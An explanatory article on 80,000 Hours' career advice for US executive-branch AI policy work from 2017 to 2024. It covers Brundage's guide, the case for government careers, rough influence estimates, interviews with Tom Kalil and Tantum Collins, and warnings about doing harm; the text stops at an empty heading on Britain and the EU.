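# 80,000 Hours' career advice on government roles in AI policy

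## 80,000 Hours and its first guide to AI policy work, 2017

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Since 2017 it has published guides, career reviews and podcast interviews on working in government, mostly in the US executive branch, to shape policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The first guide, Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, came out on 7 June 2017.

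Ben Todd and William MacAskill started the organisation in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford. Its name refers to the length of a typical career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year for 40 years. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry, it moved towards research, advocacy and policy work. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in early 2025 it turned most of its effort to AI. Charity law bars it from recommending that people work for, or give money to, particular parties or candidates.

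By January 2026 the organisation had received about £45 million in donations. More than £20 million of that came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, as its staff explain in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

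Open Philanthropy's support for 80,000 Hours began in 2017. In May of that year, a month before Brundage's guide appeared, it published a recommendation for a grant of $1,125,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It expected the work to be valuable and cost-effective, but it found some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they credited the organisation with more impact than was reasonable, partly by understating what the rest of the movement had contributed. The same doubts apply to the figure that 80,000 Hours gives today, of over 3,000 people who say they significantly changed their career plans because of it. That figure does not measure any effect on policy. Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, also commented on drafts of Brundage's guide and answered questions for its appendix.

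### How it judges a career

The framework in 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* has four main parts: the impact a role allows, career capital, personal fit, and supportive conditions such as decent pay and likeable colleagues. Two of these, and the idea of expected value behind them, need explaining.

Career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position to have impact later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) lists skills, connections, credentials, character and savings as career capital. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well someone can expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field, if they work at it. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes.

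A rescue operation can illustrate expected value, fit and career capital. In the example from 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, an operation with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives saved. 80,000 Hours treats fit as a rough multiplier, so a leader twice as good as the usual one would raise the figure to twenty. Someone who spends the year in training saves nobody in that time, but builds career capital and may later lead rescues with much better odds.

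Little of 80,000 Hours' work involves explicit estimates of the impact of different careers, because it says such estimates leave things out and tend towards optimism. It relies instead on proxies such as career capital, and compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how possible it is to make progress on them. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* also advises patience, because most people seem to have little impact in their first couple of jobs and productivity in most fields seems to peak between 40 and 50. Another rule, which matters a good deal for government work, is that the less certain people are about the long run, the more they should prefer "flexible" career capital, which is useful in many roles, to the "narrow" kind that speeds them towards one.

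### The US executive branch

The executive branch of the US government, headed by the president, consists of the White House offices and the federal departments and agencies. Two White House offices come up repeatedly in advice on AI: the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy. Departments such as Defense and State are far larger than these offices.

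Two kinds of officials work in these places. The roughly 4,000 political appointees are chosen by an administration and usually leave when it does. Civil servants are formally nonpartisan career employees who stay when the presidency changes hands. The Senior Executive Service (SES), which Congress created in 1978, links the two groups. Its members hold the senior posts just below the top appointees and often report directly to Senate-confirmed agency heads. The Congressional Research Service (2026) put its membership at 6,647 in April 2026. Most are career staff, since the law allows political appointees to fill at most a tenth of SES posts (Congressional Research Service, *The Senior Executive Service*, overview). A person can therefore reach a high position in the executive branch either by rising slowly through the career ranks or by joining an administration, with the risk of leaving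 a few years later.

### Brundage's guide and its two distinctions

When he wrote the guide, Brundage was a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, and was finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University. He had earlier worked on energy policy in Washington. The 2017 guide is a researcher's view of government from outside, whereas two years later 80,000 Hours consulted serving officials for *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. Wiblin (2017) questioned Brundage about the guide in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, the first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, published on 6 June.

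80,000 Hours has edited the guide since then. The page now opens with a notice that the content is likely to be outdated, and links to the later article on US careers and to a reading from 2022. Much of the text still dates from 2017. For instance, it describes OpenAI as a company that had not existed two years before.

Brundage defined AI policy broadly, as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, and divided it into short-term and long-term policy. Short-term policy covered current issues, such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covered problems that would arise or greatly increase only once AI was far more advanced, such as accidents with superintelligent systems or instability between states. He admitted that the line was "not very solid", because the long-term problems might come sooner than many people expected,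 and some of the economic ones might come later than the safety ones.

The distinction mattered because long-term work was neglected. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy was specifically about highly capable systems that might exist in future, while work on subjects like driverless cars and drones was larger and growing faster. He gave no count of jobs or papers to support the figure, so it is best read as an insider's impression. When 80,000 Hours compares problems, it assumes that an extra person adds more in a neglected field. Brundage also thought long-term work had much larger stakes and less developed ideas, so he expected contributions to it to bring greater benefits.

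He saw value in short-term work. It gave people experience and credibility, some of its tools might carry over to more powerful systems, and those who did it could be surer that the problem was real. It was also a practical option, because although only a small share of the work went to long-term questions, there were not necessarily jobs for everyone who wanted to increase that share. Wiblin remarked that he often met very able people who were keen to help when few groups were hiring. Brundage suggested searching widely and taking work in neighbouring fields.

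Brundage also distinguished researchers, who develop and evaluate policy ideas, from practitioners, who carry them out, though one person could do some of both. Practitioners needed stronger social skills. In the appendix, Beckstead thought that being good at office politics was likely to be very important for practitioners and less essential for researchers. Brundage leaned towards research for the time being. He argued that there were few good proposals to promote, so strategic analysis and working out feasible solutions had more long-term value than advocacy. He urged people with research experience to strongly consider policy research.

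### What he advised about government

Government was not an obvious place for long-term research. Brundage thought governments were typically not at the cutting edge of new policy ideas, though this might change as AI became more important to security and the economy. His nearly complete list of organisations doing serious long-term work consisted of university centres, companies and think tanks. He added, more tentatively, that such work might also be possible in government, at OSTP or at defence and intelligence bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

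Somebody in office would eventually have to put the ideas into effect, but nobody yet knew which office, because that would depend on the policies people developed in the intervening years. Brundage suggested considering the National Security Council, OSTP, Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission and the main AI companies, without choosing between them. All else equal, a person higher up in a government or a major AI company was more likely to be able to determine policy as AI matured. He therefore advised readers to build career capital, aim gradually for higher and more relevant positions in the executive or legislative branch, and be ready to move if a change in the political climate favoured a different agency. He also advised them to position themselves to enter or leave government during big shifts in power. Because the pool of talent was small, he saw some chance of very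 quick promotion, and recommended applying for key roles as soon as they opened, with a back-up plan.

This advice applies the preference for flexible career capital to a bureaucracy. It rests on Brundage's expectation that long-term policy practice, as opposed to research, would not become especially critical for years. People without clear credentials in long-term AI issues could therefore spend the next few years learning, and would know more about which organisations mattered by the time they had to choose. Carrick Flynn, who had also commented on the guide, made the underlying argument in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He argued that much concrete policy work had to wait until researchers had settled some basic strategic questions, and that until then most interested people, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly. He advised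 them to build their abilities and try to reach influential positions, so they would be ready when clearer policy directions emerged.

Wiblin pointed out to Brundage that someone following this plan might rise steadily and end up on a congressional committee that turned out to have little say. Brundage replied that no single job locks anyone in, and that someone whose committee was losing relevance should consider "jumping ship", since their political capital and skills would still be useful elsewhere. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the person will notice the shift in time and that the next office will want them. His stronger argument was that government work could matter even far from the laboratories, because governments frame issues and bring people together. In 2016, for example, OSTP held four workshops with experts in law, economics, AI and safety, and turned them into a report,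 *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

The interview also shows how few government roles Brundage could recommend in the first months of the Trump administration. He would have recommended OSTP, but it had no nominee for director, and he did not know the administration's agenda on AI. He thought senior military roles in policy or strategy were worth considering, though he would not recommend military roles across the board. He also thought experience of arms control, including at the State Department, could be very valuable, because people working on AI safety had little of it. When Wiblin asked whether there was any vacancy he wished someone would fill, Brundage named a policy research post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

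### Ways in

Brundage thought there was no substitute for working in or around government or companies, because much of the useful knowledge, such as who the key people are and how to influence decisions, does not appear in books. For Americans, he highlighted the Science and Technology Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a well-established way for people with recent doctorates to gain policy experience. He also listed the Presidential Management Fellowship, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the White House Fellows, and internships in the White House, Congress or a federal agency. He told Wiblin that the AAAS programme places scientists in Congress and the executive branch. He had heard it was good for building career capital, but warned that it would not necessarily put anyone in the right position to solve AI policy problems within the next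 few months.

For the UK, he suggested assisting a member of parliament or joining the civil service, through the Fast Stream (its graduate entry scheme) or in a post at the department then responsible for business and energy. Working on a political campaign could also teach useful skills.

A technical background was a particular asset. Few people with strong training in AI worked in policy, and Brundage called moving from AI into policy an especially exciting path, provided that they also acquired policy expertise or found colleagues who had it. People coming from policy needed to know enough about AI to talk with researchers, and he suggested reading roughly three papers a week.

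He rated state and local government low, seeing jobs there mainly as a way to gain experience. He made exceptions for especially prominent jurisdictions such as California, whose rules might set an example for other states or the federal government. 80,000 Hours later rated state governments more highly.

### The risk of encouraging an arms race

Brundage warned that people who took up long-term policy could accidentally do more harm than good. Someone might make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence offers a strategic advantage over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation. Poor or sensationalist analysis could also discredit the field. He advised them to be cautious and to talk in detail with experts first.

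Brundage told Wiblin that if safety measures slow a system down or make it less capable, competing companies or countries have a reason to skimp on them, for fear of losing the lead. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had modelled such a race in the paper *Racing to the Precipice*, but Brundage saw more reason for optimism than their assumptions allowed. As a possible remedy, he suggested giving developers access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, though he stressed that he had not fully worked out the idea.

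He therefore thought countries would clearly benefit from having experts on staff who understood AI and could deal with crises, but he was much less sure about governments leading the technology's development, since that might only intensify the race. The warning applies especially to some of the offices he recommended, because officials at the National Security Council and the Defense Department have to think about rivals as part of their job. A newcomer there would have to argue for cooperation to colleagues who have good reasons to want an advantage, and the guide offers little advice on how to do that.

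Wiblin asked whether people should stay out until they understood the subject well. Brundage thought the concern reasonable, but pointed out that there would be a lot of noise about AI whatever any one person did, and that someone with something to contribute also took a risk by not acting. He suggested that people check their beliefs against surveys of experts, build confidence gradually, and stay modest about the areas they knew least.

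## The case for joining the US government, 2019 to 2022

In 2017 Brundage had leaned towards research, because few policy ideas were ready for officials to carry out. Early in 2019 Niel Bowerman, 80,000 Hours' new in-house specialist on AI policy careers, argued more directly in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* for going into government. The article now appears as *Working in US AI policy* (2019). 80,000 Hours revised it in July 2023, so not everything in it dates from 2019.

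When 80,000 Hours announced the article, it said it had spoken several times with three senior US government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several people who had advised government from universities and nonprofits. It had also consulted AI researchers and experts at foundations. Most of these people had chosen careers in or near government or AI, so they were likely to think fairly well of such careers.

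The 2019 summary held that the US government was likely to be a key actor in how advanced AI is developed and used. It saw a "race to the bottom" on AI safety, which Brundage had also feared, as one of the main dangers, and thought governments could either worsen or prevent it. Good outcomes therefore seemed more likely if government had more thoughtful people who understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. 80,000 Hours thought there was room for hundreds of them. It recommended the path especially to Americans who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning, and warned that some of the best long-term posts would not be open to foreigners.

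In an earlier version of the advice, excerpted on the donor website Giving Compass, Bowerman named only DeepMind and OpenAI as leading laboratories and reported little sign of governments engaging with the more speculative, long-term risks. By 2023, 80,000 Hours had revised the advice, adding Anthropic to the list, quoting President Biden on the need for new AI laws, and putting "potentially catastrophic risks" in the opening sentence.

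Readers could start before advanced AI arrived. 80,000 Hours advised them to look for areas where current decisions would be hard to reverse later, such as visas for AI researchers, controls on foreign investment in AI start-ups, and military uses. Brundage had come to a similar view. In 80,000 Hours' 2019 podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, he called the distinction between short-term and long-term policy "super overblown" and admitted he had helped to spread it. He now thought both plausibly involved the same organisations, and possibly the same policy steps.

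### Four arguments

In the 2023 text, 80,000 Hours gives four reasons to pursue the career: the government is powerful, individuals can have a large effect inside it, it lacks people who understand AI, and people who take these jobs keep good options if AI policy does not work out.

The federal government spends about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. It can also tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require companies to put its contracts first. The armed forces have a reason to be interested in AI because the US relies on better technology to stay ahead of its rivals. The government could therefore shape AI, but 80,000 Hours accepts that how far it will do so is uncertain.

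The evidence that individual employees can make a difference comes mostly from interviews. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees interviewed could describe a large success, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and concluded only that such employees feel they can sometimes have a large influence. Several said they had more often done good by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a helpful one. 80,000 Hours also argues that elected officials, who are generalists, rely on specialists in government to help set priorities as well as carry them out.

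80,000 Hours reports that at every national security and technology conference it attended, speakers complained about the government's lack of AI expertise. It concedes that much of the demand is probably for engineers, so the complaints are weaker evidence of a need for policy specialists. More relevantly, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in the 80,000 Hours episode that political staff in every country he had visited told him they needed more to read on AI and AI policy. He said this while recommending newsletters, and noted that he wrote one.

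80,000 Hours argues that officials have good fallback options because they can move to other serious problems, such as pandemics or war between great powers, and because government experience helps with later jobs. Elsewhere in the article, it partly undercuts this argument by saying that officials spend most of their time on subjects other than AI to win promotion, and that some of what they learn is of little use outside government. Their career capital is therefore less flexible than it might seem.

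### Budgets per person

80,000 Hours gives a rough idea of an official's influence by dividing the discretionary federal budget, the part Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels.

| Group | People | Published budget per person | Using $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
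| SES members and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The text gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, but the published results match $1.7 trillion, the 2022 figure given in a footnote. Someone seems to have updated the table but not the sentence above it. The right-hand column shows the results for the stated $1.2 trillion, which are probably close to the 2019 results.

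Each row divides the entire budget among one group, so adding up the rows would count the same money four times. A $10 million programme counts towards the appointee at the top of the agency, the SES member below and the staff who run it, though they cannot all have full control of it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this double counting and treats the figures as an upper limit on average influence. It guesses that the method greatly exaggerates the influence of junior staff and understates that of senior staff.

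A budget is a poor measure of influence for other reasons too. An official may be responsible for a large sum whose use Congress or earlier commitments have already fixed. The official's influence depends on how much of the budget is spent better than it would have been under the next candidate for the post. Some of the most valuable actions might also cost very little. 80,000 Hours gives the example of negotiating an agreement to avoid a race to the bottom on AI safety.

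### The chance of reaching a senior post

80,000 Hours also estimates that an entrant can expect to spend 6% of their career in the SES, using what it calls a very simplistic model in which only employees in Washington rise to that level. The notes don't show how it derived this figure, and the article's own counts suggest a lower one. If careers are about equally long, the average share of working time spent in the SES equals the SES's share of jobs, which is 7,000 out of 370,000, or 1.9%. Including political appointees raises this to about 3%.

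80,000 Hours is also right that the chance of promotion to the SES is higher than the share of career time spent there. Suppose 100 people each work for 40 years, or 4,000 years in total, and spend 2% of that time, or 80 years, in the SES. If everyone who gets there stays for ten years, eight of the 100 get there, so each has an 8% chance. If they stay for 20 years, only four do. 80,000 Hours' guess that the average reader has a better than 6% chance may therefore be correct, although the 6% it starts from looks wrong.

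80,000 Hours expects its readers to do better than average because many have been to elite universities. It has no data on how such people fare in the Senior Executive Service, and relies on the common view in Washington that law graduates from Yale and Harvard rise further. It also cites its earlier estimate that these graduates had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of getting into Congress if they tried. That estimate suggests credentials help people win elections, which is different from rising through an agency.

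A further calculation supports the claim that there is room for hundreds of people. 80,000 Hours expects the issues around advanced AI to involve at least 20 senior offices, so it would like at least 20 senior officials to be familiar with those issues. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, 200 people should try (20 divided by 0.1). At 5%, the number would be 400.

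Even at 10%, only 20 people would reach a senior role at some point, and they may not all hold one at the same time. If the 200 were spread evenly across 40-year careers, and each person who succeeded spent ten years in a senior role, only about five would hold one at any given time. The estimate is precise enough to show that a few dozen entrants would probably be too few, but not to establish that 200 is the right number. 80,000 Hours added that each new person would contribute less as the field filled up, though it thought that point was a long way off.

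### Why most entrants might achieve little

In 2019, 80,000 Hours told readers there was "a chance" that the career would have little social impact. By 2023 it thought this was the median outcome. To have a large effect, a person would need to be in the right place at the right time and have the foresight to act well. AI would need to have major potential benefits or dangers, the coordination problems would need to be solvable but not so easy that others would solve them anyway, and there would need to be turning points at which a decision had lasting effects. If each of these five conditions independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%.

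The expected value can still be high if the rare successes are important enough. For example, a 3% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 30 lives, although the median result is zero. 80,000 Hours does not estimate how much good a successful AI official would do, so its view that the expected value is high is a judgement about the stakes. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have much less reason to accept that view. 80,000 Hours also warns that the career may be a bad fit for people who would lose motivation knowing they will probably have little impact.

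It is hard to be in the right place because several agencies may compete for control of AI policy, and promotion is slow. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming someone whose opinion officials seek, wherever the decisions end up being made. A person can also rise in a university or think tank and then take a political appointment, but that route is extremely competitive. Appointees also become associated with a party, which can keep them out of government when the other party wins. Civil servants avoid this problem unless they want one of the most senior jobs.

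Government is also hard to predict. So many people take part in each decision that an official may not know whether a particular action will help, except when blocking something obviously bad. 80,000 Hours hopes that political instincts improve with practice. It says it does not know how much better an official who cares about AI's long-term effects would decide than a typical talented official. This is a serious gap, because the argument for sending people with that concern into government depends on them making different decisions.

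International agreement on AI might be impossible. Decades of climate talks have not stopped global emissions from rising, although the Montreal Protocol sharply cut the gases that damage the ozone layer. 80,000 Hours thinks agreement might be easier to reach on AI than on climate change if only a few countries or companies can build the most advanced systems, but harder if being ahead brings large rewards.

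### AI companies first

In the 2023 text, 80,000 Hours said it would generally recommend a policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI over a similarly senior one in Washington. It thought the companies mattered more to AI's development in the near term, and that each senior person there probably had more influence because there were fewer of them. Staff would also learn more about AI and be less likely to have to work on unrelated subjects to get promoted. 80,000 Hours thought it would be fairly easy to move into government later.

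The list cannot date from 2019, since Anthropic did not yet exist, but that year's podcast with Clark and Brundage already covered working at OpenAI versus working in the US government. Bowerman joined Wiblin afterwards to discuss Clark's critique of the article.

The preference is in tension with the article's claim that work inside key governments is more neglected than work at the top AI companies. By 80,000 Hours' usual reasoning, an extra person should then add more in government. The two views are compatible if the companies' greater importance outweighs the neglect, or if people return to Washington with more to offer. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, the journalist Ezra Klein took nearly the opposite view. He thought too many experts were clustering in universities and AI companies, and that they had to move to Washington and spend years building relationships with people in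 government.

### Recommended routes

80,000 Hours ranked fellowships that place people in government just below a job at a leading AI company. Besides the AAAS and Presidential Management fellowships that Brundage had listed, it named the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, which is for mid-career technologists. Next came postgraduate study focused on advanced AI, followed by work at think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, jobs as congressional staff, and a prestigious master's or law degree before joining an agency. It stressed that the order was highly uncertain and depended on the person. It generally advised against entry-level agency jobs and did not recommend joining the military as a way into AI policy.

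A less familiar route was to work as a technical contractor for DARPA or IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence agencies. This is a common step towards becoming a programme manager, who often runs research projects worth over $10 million a year. Officials also recommended finding someone who was rising quickly, winning their trust and becoming indispensable. They thought this could bring more influence, and sooner, than almost any other approach, though it depends on choosing the right person.

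### Tom Kalil's 16 years in the White House

*Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is a long interview with an official who had worked in the White House throughout the Clinton and Obama administrations. Kalil started in his late twenties. During the Clinton years almost nobody reported to him, so he had to persuade people he could not command, a skill he called "influence without authority".

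Many of Kalil's methods were simple. He said he got lines into the president's speeches by finding the speechwriter who had the draft and asking. If the president agreed to attend an event, Kalil could use the date as a deadline for everyone else. When he needed his boss to win over a member of the cabinet, he drafted the email himself. He let agencies take the credit if they cared about it. When people told him their issue should be a priority, he asked who the president should call and what to ask that person to do, and many had no answer.

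Kalil also used policy windows, short periods when a previously blocked change becomes possible. During the Ebola crisis, he knew the White House was about to ask Congress for emergency money, so he had the request include additional funding for a DARPA project on producing protective antibodies much faster than a conventional vaccine. He did this mainly because the project would help with future epidemics.

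His best example of individual influence is the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Scientists described its promise to him in technical terms, and he translated these into goals such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. He persuaded the White House to back it, though no lobby had pressed him to work on it. By 2019 the programme had led to $23 billion of investment and continued under four presidents. Some of that research would presumably have been funded anyway, so the $23 billion overstates his effect, but his choice seems to have mattered. He also helped federal agencies gain the power to offer prizes of up to $50 million for solving problems, a power they had used more than 800 times.

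Kalil was proudest of the people he recruited. Maya Shankar, a neuroscientist in her late twenties, emailed him with a recommendation from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and proposed a US version of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy. She arrived with no budget, recruited 20 behavioural scientists, and started 60 projects with federal agencies.

These cases show that one person can make a large difference, but they are little evidence of how often this happens. 80,000 Hours chose to interview Kalil because he had succeeded, and it thanks him for conversations that helped shape its article on US policy careers, so his account is not independent support for that article. He attributed some of his success to luck. He volunteered early for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign, happened to know about international trade when the candidates disagreed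 on it, and met people there who later recommended him to the Clinton White House. He held political jobs close to the president, and a civil servant in the middle of a large department would have fewer of the tools he had.

Kalil also described the limits on what he could do. Announcing a policy was perhaps a third of the work, because some agencies then did as little as they could get away with. An attempt to revive the American flat-panel display industry achieved little, and the next administration reversed much of Obama's climate policy. Wiblin asked whether people or institutions mattered more, and Kalil said both did.

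Kalil explained that DARPA's projects end after about four years, which frees roughly a quarter of its $3.5 billion budget for new ones each year, and that its programme managers arrive with their own ideas. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, will not stop funding a branch of physics to make room for something else. An official with a modest budget at DARPA may therefore have more freedom than someone with a much larger budget elsewhere, a difference that the averages per person don't capture.

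Kalil described another route into government, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets an agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or certain nonprofits for up to four years without an open competition. The Act excludes for-profit companies, so people who followed the advice to start at an AI company would generally have to move to an eligible employer first.

Kalil thought officials would respond to a specific request on AI. He believed researchers could make a significant difference if enough of them called for the government to double its spending on AI safety, set out the research and its cost, and had a champion inside government. He also favoured training more people in both AI and policy, because he found it hard to imagine how that could be a mistake.

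### The position at the end of 2021

In a career review from late 2021, 80,000 Hours still saw government as the part of the field with the most room for more people. It considered policy and strategy as important as technical research on AI safety, but more neglected. Perhaps 20 to 50 people did technical safety research full time, while only a handful worked on strategy or policy with a long-term perspective.

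Until recently, newcomers had struggled to find a research post unless they could quickly become one of the top 30 or so people in the field. Some organisations had begun to hire junior and mid-career staff, but there were still few mentors or openings. 80,000 Hours told those who could not get a research post to keep building expertise or to focus on policy positions, which "could absorb hundreds of people". It advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research before pushing for any specific proposal.

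## The broader career review and its warnings, 2023 and 2024

Cody Fenwick rewrote 80,000 Hours' career review in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and politicians began to talk seriously about regulating AI. *AI governance and policy* (Fenwick, 2023) said the stakes were high enough for this work to be many people's best option, but warned them to be very careful not to make the dangers worse.

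80,000 Hours favours neglected problems, and the new attention made AI policy less neglected. In a condensed version of the review, it argued that policymakers had also become more open to regulating AI, so good work was more likely to have an effect, and that the attention might not go to the most important risks. For example, if the number of people in the field doubled, so that each newcomer added half as much, but officials became three times as likely to adopt a good proposal, a newcomer would achieve one and a half times as much as before. With other numbers a newcomer could achieve less, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about how open officials had become.

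80,000 Hours listed six kinds of work: government, research on policy and strategy, jobs at AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, independent auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. It still saw few concrete proposals ready for governments to adopt, much as Brundage had in 2017, and several experts warned it that a lot of governance research might prove useless. It expected the US federal government to matter most, but could not say which parts would matter in five years.

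### Three ways to build a career in government

In what 80,000 Hours calls the standard track, a person joins the government at a fairly low level and works their way up. For example, someone might join the Commerce Department after a master's degree, move to the State Department in their thirties, and by age 50 be running an office that negotiates on AI. The appeal is the chance to reach a senior role, though the 2019 calculations suggest that few entrants reach the top ranks.

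Specialists instead move in and out of government, and spend the rest of their time at think tanks, companies or universities becoming expert in one subject. Tantum Collins worked at DeepMind for five and a half years, held a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and then spent a year in the White House. He left to do research and was soon returning to government. Specialists find it harder to gain seniority, but their expertise sometimes matters more.

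Other people take a government job because they see a chance to do something useful right away, such as leading an important commission. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and blogger, later did something similar. According to 80,000 Hours, he spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan.

80,000 Hours advised readers to know about such openings but generally not to plan a career around them. This follows from its wider advice that people early in their careers should build career capital rather than aim for one particular high-impact job. Nobody can plan when they will be invited to lead a commission, and the people who are invited usually have a track record already. The best preparation is therefore probably several years on the standard career path or as a specialist.

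Whichever route they take, officials can gain influence by what some people call "getting visibility", which means using their position to learn who affects the policy they care about and getting to know those people, both socially and at work. If they become respected experts on an important but neglected part of the subject, colleagues start inviting them to meetings and asking for their views before making decisions. 80,000 Hours thought almost any significant government job touching on AI, or an impressive AI credential, might be enough to take someone quite far. Even a bachelor's degree in computer science could be highly valued in Washington.

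### Tantum Collins on the White House

*Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), published on 12 October, is an interview with Collins, who had been assistant director for technology strategy on OSTP's national security team. Wiblin rarely interviews people in policy jobs because they usually can't tell him what they know, but Collins could talk because he was between two White House posts. Collins spoke as a private citizen and stressed that he had seen only a small part of the government.

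Collins agreed with Wiblin that nobody in the US government was responsible for AI as a whole. OSTP tended to do longer-term thinking, while the National Security Council was closer to senior leaders' decisions but spent more of its time reacting to events. Many departments were also responsible for parts of AI policy. Collins had assumed that the Department of Energy dealt with things like wind farms, but learned on the job that its nuclear work gives it a very large budget and a lot of authority over national security.

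Wiblin asked who could step in if an AI company's software caused a disaster. Collins had not worked on this, but thought somebody would have the power to act. Who that was would depend on whether the incident looked like, for example, a cyberattack or a physical danger. He expected a fair amount of confusion at first.

Newcomers also struggle to find out how things work. Collins could learn from many documents and videos at Google, but people in government keep much of what they know in their heads and pass it on over coffee, often only to someone with the right introduction. He said that someone had to explain even the office printer in person. Organisation charts are misleading because some groups with dull names are very powerful and some with grand names are not. Wiblin and Harris also reported that he advised getting a job that comes with a security clearance if possible, since papers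 for the most senior officials often include classified material. People with foreign contacts find it harder to get a clearance, and he recommended paying a lawyer for an hour's advice on the form.

All this supports the advice to seek visibility, but it also shows that expertise may not be enough, because an expert without introductions or a clearance can miss important meetings.

Collins agreed with the career review that expertise was in short supply. He saw very few people in government with technical knowledge of AI or good contacts among those who build it, and thought such people could add a great deal. He blamed the shortage partly on the thousands of miles between Washington and the American technology industry. Wiblin worried that many technical people would "crash and burn" in Washington. Collins accepted that someone who loves theoretical discussion and hates organising large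 meetings should probably stay away, but he thought too many people had ruled themselves out.

Collins's advice on persuasion fits less well with the review. He said officials would listen to the fear that terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, because they had worried about such weapons for decades, but would probably not take seriously a story about an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips. He also suggested appealing to rivalry with China, for instance by arguing that leadership in AI safety would bring the US scientific prestige, if the speaker was willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit". This may well work, and Collins warned against taking it too far. But the review lists communication that raises tension between countries as a way of doing harm, and Brundage had feared the same thing in 2017. An official who appeals to the rivalry to win support for safety can't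 control how colleagues use that argument afterwards.

### Doing harm without noticing

80,000 Hours listed other ways people in AI governance could do damage. They might push a policy at the expense of a better one, pass a measure that has the opposite of its intended effect, or set a precedent that dangerous people later exploit. They might fund a project that turns out to be dangerous, or suppress technology that would have been extremely beneficial. They might give the impression that somebody is managing the risks when nobody is, or that the risks are smaller than they are. Advocates can also provoke a backlash, or discredit themselves and their colleagues by making misleading claims.

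An official would often struggle to spot these mistakes in time. If a rule on reporting safety tests led companies to run fewer of them, someone who counted the tests could notice within a year or two. But nobody sees what the better policy would have done, and a policy that gives false reassurance looks successful until something goes wrong. A bad precedent may cause no trouble until another government uses it. Collins put the typical White House stay at 12 to 24 months, so officials may also leave before the effects of their policies appear.

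80,000 Hours accepts most of this. It says that people have to act on incomplete information and may never know clearly whether they are doing harm. It advises them to watch for evidence of harm and change course if they find it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help with harms that leave no evidence.

Its precautions are therefore mostly things to do beforehand. It tells people to rule out, where possible, actions that might have a very bad effect, to be humble, to get training and learn from experienced colleagues, and to cooperate with others. They should take on projects that suit their abilities and influence, and should not pursue one goal as if nothing else mattered. They should also avoid steps that are hard to reverse, which is difficult in government. As 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* later pointed out, reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting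 a misguided think tank report. An official could partly follow this advice by writing an expiry date or a compulsory review into a policy, so that somebody has to look at the evidence before it continues.

Some people 80,000 Hours advised went into policy hoping to have an impact, but burned out and left. Progress can be slow, the pay is usually lower than for similar work elsewhere, and officials often have to work on subjects they care less about. Some find it demotivating to work with people who don't share their values, although policy may also attract altruists with different beliefs. Long hours and stress are most common in Congress and in senior executive branch jobs. Junior agency jobs are much calmer but carry little authority, so a person may spend years with too little influence before reaching a senior job that leaves too little time for rest.

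80,000 Hours also reported that many people in policy find the work meaningful and varied. It advised readers to talk to people in the jobs they were considering, to watch for signs of strain, and to seek support from people who understand what they care about. It did not see leaving as a failure, because the contacts and skills would still be useful in another job.

### Britain and the European Union

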